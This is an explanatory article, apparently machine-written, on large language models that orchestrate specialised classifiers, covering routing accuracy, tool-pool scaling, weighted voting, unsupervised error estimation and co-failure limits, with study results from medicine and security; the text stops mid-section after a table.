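# Large language models as orchestrators of specialised classifiers: routing, guarantees and the spread of errors

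## What is an LLM orchestrator of specialised classifiers?

An LLM orchestrator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT, that coordinates a set of more specialised models. For each input, it chooses which of them to call, reads their outputs and gives the final answer. When the specialised models are classifiers, the answer is a label, such as "malicious" for a computer file or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Researchers have built such systems for radiology, cancer care, network security and malware analysis, mostly since 2023.

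A classifier is a model that assigns an input labels from a fixed list, and a specialised classifier is one trained for a single narrow task. Classifiers normally return probabilities too. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which deals with security alerts, formally defines a classifier as a function that turns an input into K probabilities, one per label, each estimating the chance that its label is correct. The label with the highest probability is usually the answer, and its probability is the classifier's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, and so better calibrated than a more accurate one that is right 95% of the time but always reports 99.9%.

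A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a classifier by itself. The software around it provides a written description of each available tool. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This exchange is a tool call. *ORCHESTRA* (Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, in which developers define the format of a valid request in advance and the software checks each request against it. This reduces invented calls. An agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop and chooses each one based on earlier results.

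### One file, four steps

A file scanner might have three detectors, one each for PDFs, scripts and images. A user might upload "invoice.pdf", a genuine PDF with a hidden script that downloads malware when someone opens the file.

The orchestrator first chooses a detector, and correctly picks the one for PDFs. If an attacker had renamed a bare script "invoice.pdf" and the orchestrator had gone by the name, it would have sent the script to the PDF detector, which was not trained on that kind of file. The orchestrator could also have failed to call any detector. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) found that omission was the main fault of its GPT-4 cancer agent, which failed to use 8 of the 64 tools its test cases required.

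The orchestrator then calls the detector by writing a request that contains the file's location. A malformed request makes the detector fail visibly, but a well-formed request with the wrong location makes it scan some other file with no sign of an error. Weak models often fail at this step. When Ferber and colleagues tested two open-weight models (models anyone can download), Llama-3 70B failed on 42.2% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B on 50.0%, typically because the arguments were missing or wrong. GPT-4 had no such failures. All three models are now old, so the gap between GPT-4 and the other two matters more than the exact figures.

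The detector returns "malicious 0.62, benign 0.38", which the orchestrator has to interpret. It can go wrong here by treating 0.62 as a firm verdict or by ignoring that this detector's 0.62 may be badly calibrated. Finally, it issues the label, either passing on the detector's answer or overruling it. Both choices can be wrong, since it might repeat a false alarm or clear a malicious file because the visible invoice looks ordinary.

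*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a real log of the same steps, from a chest X-ray agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user asks the agent to mark the main disease on an image. The orchestrator calls a classifier that covers 18 conditions, and the classifier returns 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial lung collapse). The two add up to more than 100% because each condition gets its own yes-or-no probability. The orchestrator takes effusion as the main disease and calls a second tool to draw a box around it. However, the classifier only estimates how likely each condition is to be present, not which one matters most. The language model made that judgement itself when it picked the highest score, though this did no harm here.

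### Ways of arranging the pool

The scanner above routes each input to one member of the pool. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for making that choice into hand-written rules, classifiers trained on past routing decisions, and language models. An LLM is worth using when requests are too varied for a fixed list of types, but Google runs something close to the first step of the invented scanner without one. Google's *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024) describes a small model that identifies the type of each file from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing and sends it to the proper scanner, handling hundreds of billions of files a week. The model takes up a few megabytes and needs milliseconds per file on one processor, and Google reports average accuracy of about 99% on a test set covering more than 200 file types.

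A cascade calls its members one at a time, usually starting with the one that needs the least compute, until a stopping rule is met. Suppose a quick scan takes 1 unit of compute, a full run on an isolated test machine takes 100, and the quick scan settles 90% of files. The average is then 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 units per file, instead of 100. The stopping rule is typically a confidence threshold, so if the quick scanner gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the cascade ends before the file reaches the better tool. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) also applies "cascade" to systems that make a single choice per query, sending easy queries to small language models and hard ones to large models.

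Developers can also call several members in parallel and count their votes. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* gives content screening as an example and notes that the number of votes required sets the balance between false alarms and misses. Voting requires members that can all label the same input. It would not help in the invented scanner, because the image detector's output for a PDF is meaningless.

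In the last common arrangement, a model merges all the answers. In *ORCH* (2026), three language models from different providers analyse a question separately, and a further model compares their analyses and outputs one prediction. Unlike a majority vote, a merging model can return a label that no member proposed, so it can correct a mistake they all made or introduce a new one. Some designs prevent this, such as *ODSA* (2026), where the orchestrator directs workers, which are fresh calls to the same language model, and can accept one of their solutions but never writes its own.

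### Fixed workflows and agents

Either ordinary code or the language model can control any of these arrangements. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if developers have set its steps in code, and an "agent" if the model directs its own steps. Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026) express the difference in symbols in *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis*. A fixed pipeline computes y = fₙ(…f₁(x)), applying the same functions in the same order to every input x. An agent with a goal g keeps a record s of what has happened so far. At each step t, it selects an action aₜ = π(g, sₜ, Aₜ) from the available tools Aₜ, where π is its rule for choosing. It then observes the result, updates the record and chooses again.

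A workflow that sends PDFs to the PDF detector will send "invoice.pdf" only there, even though the file contains a hidden script. An agent could notice the script, extract it and send it to the script detector as well, but it could also stop after one call when the file needed two.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues against leaving control to the model. If every control decision has some chance of error, the chance of a fully correct run shrinks with each step. With 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, a 20-step run is fully correct only about 82% of the time. The paper describes this as a structural fault that a stronger model can reduce but not remove. The calculation holds for steps that must never be skipped, but it is too pessimistic as a general forecast, because an agent that checks results can retry a failed call or switch tools, and a labelling task may take only four or five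 steps.

Many builders combine a fixed sequence of steps with some choice of tools by the language model. The museum guide that Bellver-Soler and colleagues deployed runs eight stages in a fixed order, with a safety check before the model answers and another after it. The model can choose tools in only one stage.

### Why build one

Specialised classifiers take little compute to run and can be very accurate on their own task, but each accepts one kind of input and answers one kind of question. Most medical AI models are like this, as Yang and colleagues point out, while a diagnosis draws on scans, tissue slides, laboratory results and notes. A language model can interpret a loosely worded request and work out which specialised tools are relevant. Adding a tool is also easy. In MedRAX, it takes a short piece of code describing the tool's inputs, outputs and abilities, and no retraining.

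There is also a regulatory argument. Ferber and colleagues observe that under rules in the United States and the European Union, a medical device is expected to serve a single purpose, which makes it hard to get one model approved for everything. With a pool of narrow tools, developers can validate, update and seek approval for each one separately. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Monoliths* that a narrow model is easier to test because it faces fewer kinds of input. Theirs is a position paper, and several of them work for Martian, which builds model routers, so the paper is better read as an argument than as evidence.

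General-purpose models are sometimes more accurate than specialists. On 2,500 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, Fallahpour and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone scored 56.4% and the general-purpose Llama-3.2-90B 57.9%, while two medical vision-language models scored 39.5% and 28.7%. The medical models specialise in a whole field and were answering mixed questions, so a classifier for one disease might well do better on that disease. Still, an orchestrator's pool can include models weaker than the orchestrator itself.

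MedRAX, which combined GPT-4o with the tools, reached 63.1% on the same questions. GPT-4o had also generated those questions from published radiology cases. On SLAKE, an older set of questions, MedRAX scored 82.9% and GPT-4o alone scored 85.4%. Access to tools therefore helped on the first set but seems to have hurt slightly on SLAKE.

The cancer agent showed a much larger gain. Ferber and colleagues gave GPT-4 narrow classifiers that detect three genetic features of a tumour from microscope slides, along with image tools, web search and a library of medical documents. Across 20 simulated patients, the agent's answers covered 87.2% of the points that experts expected, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. The comparison added all of these tools at once, so it cannot show how much the slide classifiers contributed.

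In network security, *IDS-Agent* labels traffic from internet-connected devices as benign or malicious and explains the verdict. It closely fits the definition of an orchestrator because, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), it calls several machine-learning classifiers, looks up background knowledge and then decides. Microsoft's malware agent, Project Ire, is a borderline case because the language model does most of the classifying itself, using the output of tools that take programs apart or run them safely. On public sets of Windows drivers, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a precision of 0.98 (the share of flagged files that were malicious) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of malicious files that it flagged). On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify,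 a test closer to the work such an agent would get, precision was 0.89 and recall 0.26.

### From HuggingGPT to 2026

The idea took its present form in March 2023, when *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a public library of machine-learning models. The system split a request into tasks, selected a model for each, ran the models and wrote a reply from the results. To keep the list of candidates short, it filtered models by task type and offered ChatGPT only the most downloaded ones. It therefore selected models by their written descriptions and popularity, without measuring which model was right on which inputs.

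Developers then moved from general assistants to systems for single fields, and MedRAX, the cancer agent and Project Ire all appeared in 2025. Microsoft plans to use Project Ire in its Defender security products under the name Binary Analyzer, according to its *Project Ire* page. By July 2026, *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had counted 557 studies of medical agents, though most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations and old records. In cancer care, the review *Precision oncology* found only one study with direct evidence on a truly autonomous agent, by Ferber and colleagues. MedRAX is still used as a baseline. *EATS* (November 2026) runs it with six tools and a prompt that tells the model to assess their outputs critically, which addresses the trouble its developers had reported with tools that contradict each other.

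### A good choice and a good label

For systems of this kind, the most important distinction is between choosing a suitable model and producing a correct answer. In HuggingGPT's own evaluation, human experts reviewed its handling of 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, its choice of models passed their check 93.9% of the time, but it resolved only 63.1% of the requests. Faulty planning caused some of the failures, and many requests were for images or speech rather than labels.

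For a single classifier the relation is easy to write down. Let p be the share of inputs on which the called classifier is right, k the share of those right answers that the orchestrator keeps, and r the share of wrong answers that it replaces with the right label. The accuracy of the final label is then

p·k + (1 − p)·r.

If a classifier is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and an orchestrator keeps 95% of its right answers (k = 0.95) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (r = 0.2), the final label is right 87.5% of the time. This is worse than passing the classifier's answer through unchanged. To break even, the orchestrator would have to correct 45% of the wrong answers to make up for overruling 5% of the right ones, which are nine times as common. Better routing raises p, while k and r depend on what the orchestrator does after the classifier has answered.

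## How does the orchestrator choose which classifier to call, and how often is it right?

An orchestrator can choose a classifier by following fixed rules, reading a description of each one, predicting from past results which will succeed, or using a policy learned through trial and error. How often it chooses well depends heavily on the request and the classifiers available. Good systems are right about 95% of the time when requests are explicit and the tools are clearly different. But when requests were vague and there were hundreds of overlapping tools, three models from OpenAI and Anthropic called fewer than 40% of the suitable tools on average. Most of this evidence comes from choosing among general software tools, agents or language models, and very little from choosing among narrow classifiers.

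### Keyword rules and tool descriptions

A rule-based router searches each request for words that point to one member of the pool, such as "map" for an agent that maps data fields. It needs no training data and almost no compute, and its choices are predictable. But a new member receives no requests until developers write rules for it. They may also have to revise old rules, because a word that used to fit one member may now fit two.

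A prompted language model needs only descriptions of the classifiers to choose between them. Many tools now connect to language models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model then receives only a tool's name, description and input format. A typical description would give a classifier's purpose, but not its error rate or the kinds of patients on whom it fails. Adding a classifier requires only a new description, though a longer list can also cause the model to misroute requests it used to route correctly.

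Siddharth, Garai and colleagues compared the two methods in IBM software for monitoring computer systems (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026). The orchestrator had to send each of 351 requests to one of four agents. Of these, 289 were for schema mapping (matching the data fields of two products), 30 for database queries, 29 for charts and 3 for deleting old monitoring records. The agents are language models with tools rather than classifiers, but the routing problem is the same. A router built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, chose the right agent for 94.3% of requests.

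That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a router that ignored the request and always chose schema mapping would be right for 289 of 351 requests, or 82%. Such a router scores poorly on macro-F1, which gives every agent equal weight. For each agent, precision P is the share of requests sent to it that belonged there, and recall R is the share of requests belonging to it that reached it. The agent's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low, and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores. For the router that always chooses schema mapping, P is 0.82 and R is 1 on that agent, so its F1 is 0.90. The other three agents score 0, so macro-F1 is 0.90/4 = 0.23.

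The Llama router's macro-F1 was 0.827, so it handled most of the rarer requests correctly. But macro-F1 weights all classes equally, so a quarter of this score depends on only three requests. Misrouting one of them in an otherwise perfect run would have lowered macro-F1 by about 0.05.

The deployed system was a hybrid that applied keyword rules first and used the language model only if no rule matched. It scored slightly lower than the language model alone on both measures. The rules recognised nearly all the schema-mapping requests, because almost all of them started with "map". But most database queries started with phrases like "Show me", and the rules sent many of these to the chart agent. The language model would have routed most of them correctly, but it never received them. Siddharth and colleagues suggest using rules only for patterns that are almost always right, or passing the rules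 to the model as hints. A program generated the requests and their correct answers. Real engineers probably use more varied wording, which would make fixed rules even less reliable.

### What happens as the pool grows

The most detailed benchmark of how well orchestrators choose tools is *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026). Gillespie and Perry tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pools of different sizes, drawn from a workplace assistant's 110 agents and 584 tools. When a request named the tool ("send a Gmail"), F1 stayed above 90% throughout. When a request only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"), F1 fell as the pool grew from 51 to 584 tools, from 58.2% to 42.1% for GPT-5.4, from 63.7% to 40.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 66.3% to 45.9% for Sonnet. These scores are averages over requests, each of which could have several suitable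 tools.

F1 fell partly because of how it is calculated. The average number of suitable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 as the pool grew, and a router that calls one of three equivalent email tools loses recall even though one is enough. For an orchestrator that needs only one good classifier, a more informative measure is the share of requests that reached at least one suitable tool, which was 69% for GPT-5.4 with all 584 tools on the list. Precision also fell, from 68% to 60%, so a larger share of the model's choices were wrong. The most common mistake was to call a general-purpose agent when a specific tool was available. An orchestrator of classifiers could make the same mistake by sending a scan to a general image model when the pool contains a classifier for the disease in question.

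The usual remedy is a shortlist, in which a search model picks the 20 tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request and the language model chooses among those. With the full pool of tools, this raised F1 by 10 to 11 points for all three models, and GPT-5.4 then reached at least one suitable tool for 80% of requests. Gillespie and Perry also tested 1,435 real user requests labelled by three linguists, where F1 rose by 10 to 17 points but still reached only 44% to 46%. On a fixed set of 731 requests tested at every pool size, the gain with the full pool was only 3 points, so the benefit varies a lot with the requests.

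A shortlist can also cause errors, because the language model cannot choose a tool that the search has dropped. This happened for about 9% of requests. A search that only matched words was worse than no shortlist, because many of the tools had similar vocabulary. Even when Gillespie and Perry built shortlists that always contained every suitable tool, F1 fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the pool grew, so better search cannot solve the whole problem. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) likewise identifies similarity between options as the main cause of the decline.

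Other studies find the same general pattern, with exceptions:

- *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.7% accuracy with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120.
- Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, found that longer lists made a model more likely to call nothing, with the rate rising from 8% to 19%. Their tool descriptions were long, and the most that fitted into a model's input ranged from 98 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 774 for Gemini-3-Flash.
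- In *TRACER* (2026), showing 5 of 128 tools beat showing all of them for three of four models, by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4. On a set of banking tasks, though, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.
- *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) found no benefit from shortlists longer than 20. Letting a trained model choose from the shortlist improved success by about 13% over simply taking the top search result.
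- In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), the search step found only 44% of the needed tools in a pool of 2,000. Replacing open-ended retries after a miss with a short fixed sequence raised success from 4 to 9 tasks out of 10, though ten tasks is a very small test.

Medical orchestrators usually have far fewer tools than this. MedRAX had six in one recent comparison, and the two radiology systems described below have 10 and 24. For these systems, overlap between tools is likely to matter more than the number of tools. Two chest X-ray classifiers might cover many of the same diseases and differ mainly in the patients they were trained on, which a short description may not mention. None of these studies tested a set of tools with that kind of overlap.

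### Predicting which member will succeed

To choose between similar members, a router needs evidence of how each has performed. It can, for example, look up similar past cases. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* to choose between a direct answer from GPT-4o and a slower agent with tools. They ran both on 87 questions and stored the answers and running times, but not which answers were correct. For each new question, a search finds the most similar stored cases, and a language model reads them before choosing.

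The method improved the routing score by an average of 37.9% over a plain prompt. This figure is probably too high, because the 87 stored questions also served as one of the three test sets. The method needs no training, and developers only have to run a new member on the stored questions to add it.

The alternative is to train a small model on past results. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained a version of DistilBERT, a text classifier with 67 million parameters, to choose which of eight language models should write a tool call. This router picks the model that does the orchestrator's work, not the tool, but the same method could work for a pool of classifiers that all label the same kind of input.

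For training, Agarwal and colleagues ran about 78,000 queries through all eight models and recorded which ones produced a correct call. On a new query, the router gives each model m a raw score zₘ. A fitted curve turns it into a calibrated probability of success,

pₘ = 1 / (1 + e^−(aₘzₘ + bₘ)),

where aₘ and bₘ come from held-out queries. A further small model takes all eight probabilities and estimates the chance that every model will fail. If that chance is too high, the router abstains. Otherwise it picks the cheapest model whose pₘ passes a threshold, or the one with the highest pₘ if none does. Agarwal and colleagues tuned the thresholds on past data to meet a cost target, which does not amount to a formal guarantee on new queries.

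On 9,746 test queries, the router's choice led to a correct call 78.3% of the time. Random choice gave 66.9%, and always using the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, gave 75.6%. Perfect routing would have reached 85.7%, since all eight models failed on the other 14.3%. The router thus achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over GPT-5.3-chat (2.6 points out of 10.1), but the stronger reason to use it is that it cost 59% less.

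The router's error rate rose from 0.1% on queries that all eight models could answer to 62.7% on queries that only one could. The higher figure matters for specialised classifiers, because often only one of them suits a given input. But routing errors could be much rarer with specialists, because it is usually easier to tell a chest X-ray from a brain scan than to predict which of eight general language models will fail.

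The router's abstention did not transfer well. On queries like those in training, it abstained on 56.9% of the cases that every model got wrong, but on a benchmark held out from training, it abstained on only 2.8% of such cases. Its choice of model transferred better. On the held-out benchmark, routing still matched or beat using any one model alone, but so did a simple method that looked up the ten most similar past queries.

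A trained router of this kind has one output per member, so developers must retrain it whenever the pool changes. For Switchcraft, running the models to get labels cost about $2,300, and training took under an hour on four graphics processors (GPUs). Guo and colleagues trained their router on a much larger set of about 2.25 million examples. For medical classifiers, the main obstacle would probably be getting enough cases with a known correct diagnosis.

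### Choosing from a closed list

A language model that writes out its tool calls can misname an argument or make up a value. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, avoid this by giving the choice to a separate decision model, a language model adapted to assign a probability to each option on a fixed list without writing text. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement.

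The decision model picks the tool that best fits the request, with "none of these" as an extra option. If the top two tools are within 0.3 of each other in probability, the model picks the one whose inputs match the values in the request. It then estimates the probability that the chosen tool can do the task, and the agent declines if this is below 0.5. Ordinary code lists the possible values for each argument, mostly from the request, and the decision model picks among them. If a required value is missing, the agent prompts the user for it.

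Tzanis and Klontzas tested six decision models on 1,952 requests, using one list of 42 imaging tools and another of 115 biomedical tools. No tool could serve 307 of the requests, so the right response to those was to decline. The best System 1 agent responded correctly 97.0% of the time and the weakest 91.7%. The best of nine ordinary language models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, reached 95.2%.

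The System 1 agents had a small advantage over the ordinary models in choosing tools, and it depended on the decision model. All the models were small enough to run on a single GPU, so the comparison does not cover the leading commercial models. The ordinary models received only the request and the tool list, and a prompt that told them when to decline might have helped. The difference was larger in the arguments passed to the tools. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the ordinary models' calls contained at least one made-up value, compared with none of the System 1 agents' 10,888 calls.

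Every system had the most trouble declining when a tool did the right task but on the wrong type of input. An orchestrator makes a similar mistake when it sends a renamed script to a PDF detector. Developers can add a tool to the list without retraining, as with a prompted language model, but the choice of tool still depends on how good the descriptions are.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

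Some tasks need a series of tool calls, where the best next call depends on earlier results. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator for such a task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. Their system, *RadAgent*, writes reports on chest CT scans. Its orchestrator is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and its ten tools include a classifier for 18 conditions. The orchestrator starts with a draft report from CT-Chat, a model that reads CT scans directly, then works through a nine-part checklist, choosing at each step what to check and which tool to use.

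During training, the orchestrator made eight attempts at each scan. The training method, GRPO, scores every attempt and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. The score combined the accuracy of the report with several measures of tool use, including the share of calls that ran without error, the variety of tools and whether the order of calls made sense. The orchestrator stopped following the checklist without the reward for sensible ordering, but when that reward was included from the start, it explored fewer sequences and wrote worse reports. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore introduced the reward partway through training.

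The trained agent's macro-F1, averaged over the 18 conditions, was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's, at roughly 22% compared with 16%. Both scores are low. An untrained version with the same tools and checklist already beat CT-Chat on this measure, so the tools account for part of the gain. Training helped most clearly on scans from a different hospital system, where the untrained agent scored below CT-Chat on micro-F1 and the trained agent scored above it. Micro-F1 pools all the conditions, so common ones count more.

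The trained agent was also harder to mislead. When a prompt included a false hint about a condition, it kept 83.7% of its originally correct findings, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat. All these scores rate the finished reports, so they do not measure how often the agent chose the best tool.

A learned policy is probably the method here most closely tied to its pool of tools. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that RadAgent may become suboptimal as its tools change, and they recommend retraining it when that happens. Developers could add a better classifier in minutes, but the agent might keep using the old tools because those earned rewards in training.

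### One orchestrator or several

Developers can also divide the choice among several agents, each with its own part of the pool. *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs on brain MRI scans with 24 tools. In one, a single agent had all the tools. The other two used separate agents for preparing images, outlining tumours and analysing the results. With "agents as tools", one agent calls another as it would a tool, through a formatted request and response. With "handoffs", an agent passes control to another along with the full history of the case.

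In two of the three tasks, the system had to answer questions about measurements from either a single scan or several scans over time. In the third, it had to judge how each of 30 patients was responding to treatment, using a standard set of criteria called RANO. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Agents as tools | Handoffs | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scan (769 questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.977 |
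| | GPT-5.4 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.858 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Scans over time (809 questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.859 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.812 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| RANO response (30 patients) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.833 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.800 |

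On the RANO task, Claude's scores correspond to 22 of 30 patients for agents as tools, and 25 or 26 for the other two designs. The one-patient difference between handoffs and the single agent is too small to favour either. The evidence against agents as tools is stronger, because that design came last for every model on every task.

Erdur and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor communication between the agents. Some ran unnecessary preparation steps, such as removing the skull from an image a second time, which altered the scan and made the tumour outlines less accurate. With Gemini, this design also made 21 errors in the outlining step on the scans taken over time, while the other two designs made none. Many of these errors were wrong choices of tool, particularly for patients who had already had surgery.

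Choosing the right tools did not ensure a correct answer. GPT-5.4 with handoffs made exactly the expected tool calls in 64 runs, but in 17 of them the answer contained at least one mistake.

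## How much can a pool of classifiers gain from being combined?

Suppose three classifiers label the same file as malicious or benign. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best classifier alone. The two weak classifiers correct the strong one on 3.6% of files (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), but they wrongly outvote it on 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4).

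Combining classifiers helps only if the system has a good estimate of how reliable each one is. In the studies below, nearly all of them on pools of language models, a router that always chose the best model for each input would have beaten the best single model by roughly 2 to 31 percentage points. Trained routers usually captured less than 15% of that gain. Systems that weighed several answers together and decided case by case whether to make another call did better.

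### Weighting the votes

The standard remedy is to give each vote a weight equal to the log-odds that the classifier is right,

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its accuracy. The weights in the example are 2.20 for the strong classifier and 0.41 for each weak one. The system adds up the weights behind each label and picks the label with the larger total. The two weak classifiers together have only 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and accuracy returns to 90%.

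The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the two labels are equally common, a "malicious" vote from a classifier with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by p/(1 − p), and a "benign" vote divides them by the same factor. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with the 1982 proof that no other rule based on the votes alone makes fewer errors. If malicious files are rare, the system adds the log of their prior odds to the total. When all members are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is a plain majority vote, as *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves.

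Many classifiers make one kind of error much more often than the other, so the weight of a vote should depend on which label the classifier chose. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) uses a separate accuracy for each of two labels. If a detector flags 60% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones, its "malicious" vote has a weight of ln(0.60/0.01) = 4.09, while its "benign" vote has a weight of ln(0.99/0.40) = 0.91. With more than two labels, even a classifier that is usually wrong should sometimes get a large weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which applies these weights to language models, uses ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) for a classifier with accuracy p on K labels. A classifier that picks the right one of ten labels 40% of the time gets a weight of 1.79.

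The weak classifiers in the example never change the label, but they affect how certain it is. The label is right 95% of the time when both agree with the strong classifier and 80% of the time when both disagree. An orchestrator could use that difference to decide when to abstain. If each weak classifier were right 80% of the time, their combined weight of 2.77 would exceed the strong one's 2.20, so they would change the label whenever both voted against it. The vote would then be right 92.8% of the time.

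In practice, developers have to estimate each p from labelled test cases. A classifier that gets all 20 of its test cases right would get an infinite log-odds weight and decide every vote. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the safer weight p − ½, but it undervalues very accurate members. Five classifiers at 60% would then outvote one at 99% by 0.50 to 0.49, whereas with log-odds weights the more accurate classifier would win by 4.60 to 2.03. Developers with few labels also have to choose how to use them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, found that using labels to calibrate the whole panel was usually better than using them to find and remove its weakest members.

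### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each member's error rates with no labelled cases at all. It works because independent classifiers that are often right must also often agree. If two of them have accuracies p₁ and p₂, make errors equally often on both labels and agree on a share a of inputs, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

In the opening example, the strong classifier agrees with each weak one on 58% of files, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the two pairs that include the strong classifier and 0.04 for the third. Solving the three equations recovers the strong classifier's accuracy from agreement alone: (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p₁ = 0.9. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends the idea to larger pools, using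 the covariances between all pairs of classifiers.

The same equations have a mirror-image solution, in which the three classifiers are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. The classifiers' rates of agreement fit both solutions equally well, so the method needs an extra assumption to choose between them. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which combines narrow classifiers for particle-collider data, assumes that more than half of them beat random guessing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

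Dawid and Skene's own procedure handles any number of labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it in terms of a confusion matrix for each classifier, a table C in which the entry C(k, l) is the probability that the classifier returns label l when the true label is k. The procedure starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats two steps:

1. For each input, estimate the probability of every possible true label k. This is proportional to how common k is, multiplied by C(k, l) for the label l that each classifier returned.
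2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the truth, and recount how common each label is and how often each classifier confuses one with another.

The procedure stops when the estimates barely change. With only two classifiers, there is only one agreement rate, so the calculation above has no unique solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the procedure to two language-model classifiers and took its starting values from 400 labels written by people.

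The method can fail badly when errors are not independent. Suppose the two weak classifiers are identical. They agree on every file, so the same equations estimate their accuracy at 100% and the strong classifier's at 58%. The weighted vote then follows the identical pair and is right 60% of the time. Two chest X-ray classifiers trained on the same public images could cause a milder version of this failure. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) addresses the problem by grouping classifiers that share errors. For a small pool, it suggests choosing the most accurate classifiers that all come from different groups.

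### The co-failure ceiling

However a system chooses between its members' answers, there are inputs it cannot get right. Let β be the co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. A router, a vote or a cascade outputs some member's answer, so it must be wrong on all of those inputs, and its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. An oracle, an imaginary chooser that always picks a correct member when there is one, reaches exactly 1 − β. If the best single member has accuracy A, the most that any such system can gain over it is

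(1 − β) − A,

which is the share of inputs where the best member is wrong and some other member is right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this limit on 67 language models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. On 330 competition mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time and the oracle 94.8%. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, so β was 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Anyone considering a router can use the lower end of that interval to check how accurate it could be. If β is at least 3.0%, no method of choosing among these models' answers can be right more than 97.0% of the time on similar problems. If the possible gain is smaller than the cost of the extra calls, routing is not worth building for accuracy.

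Developers more often report how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models, but pairwise correlation cannot determine β. Chen's proof uses three classifiers that are each wrong half the time, with each pair wrong together a quarter of the time. Two quite different pools fit that description:

| Classifiers wrong on an input | Share of inputs, pool A | Share of inputs, pool B |
|---|---|---|
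| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

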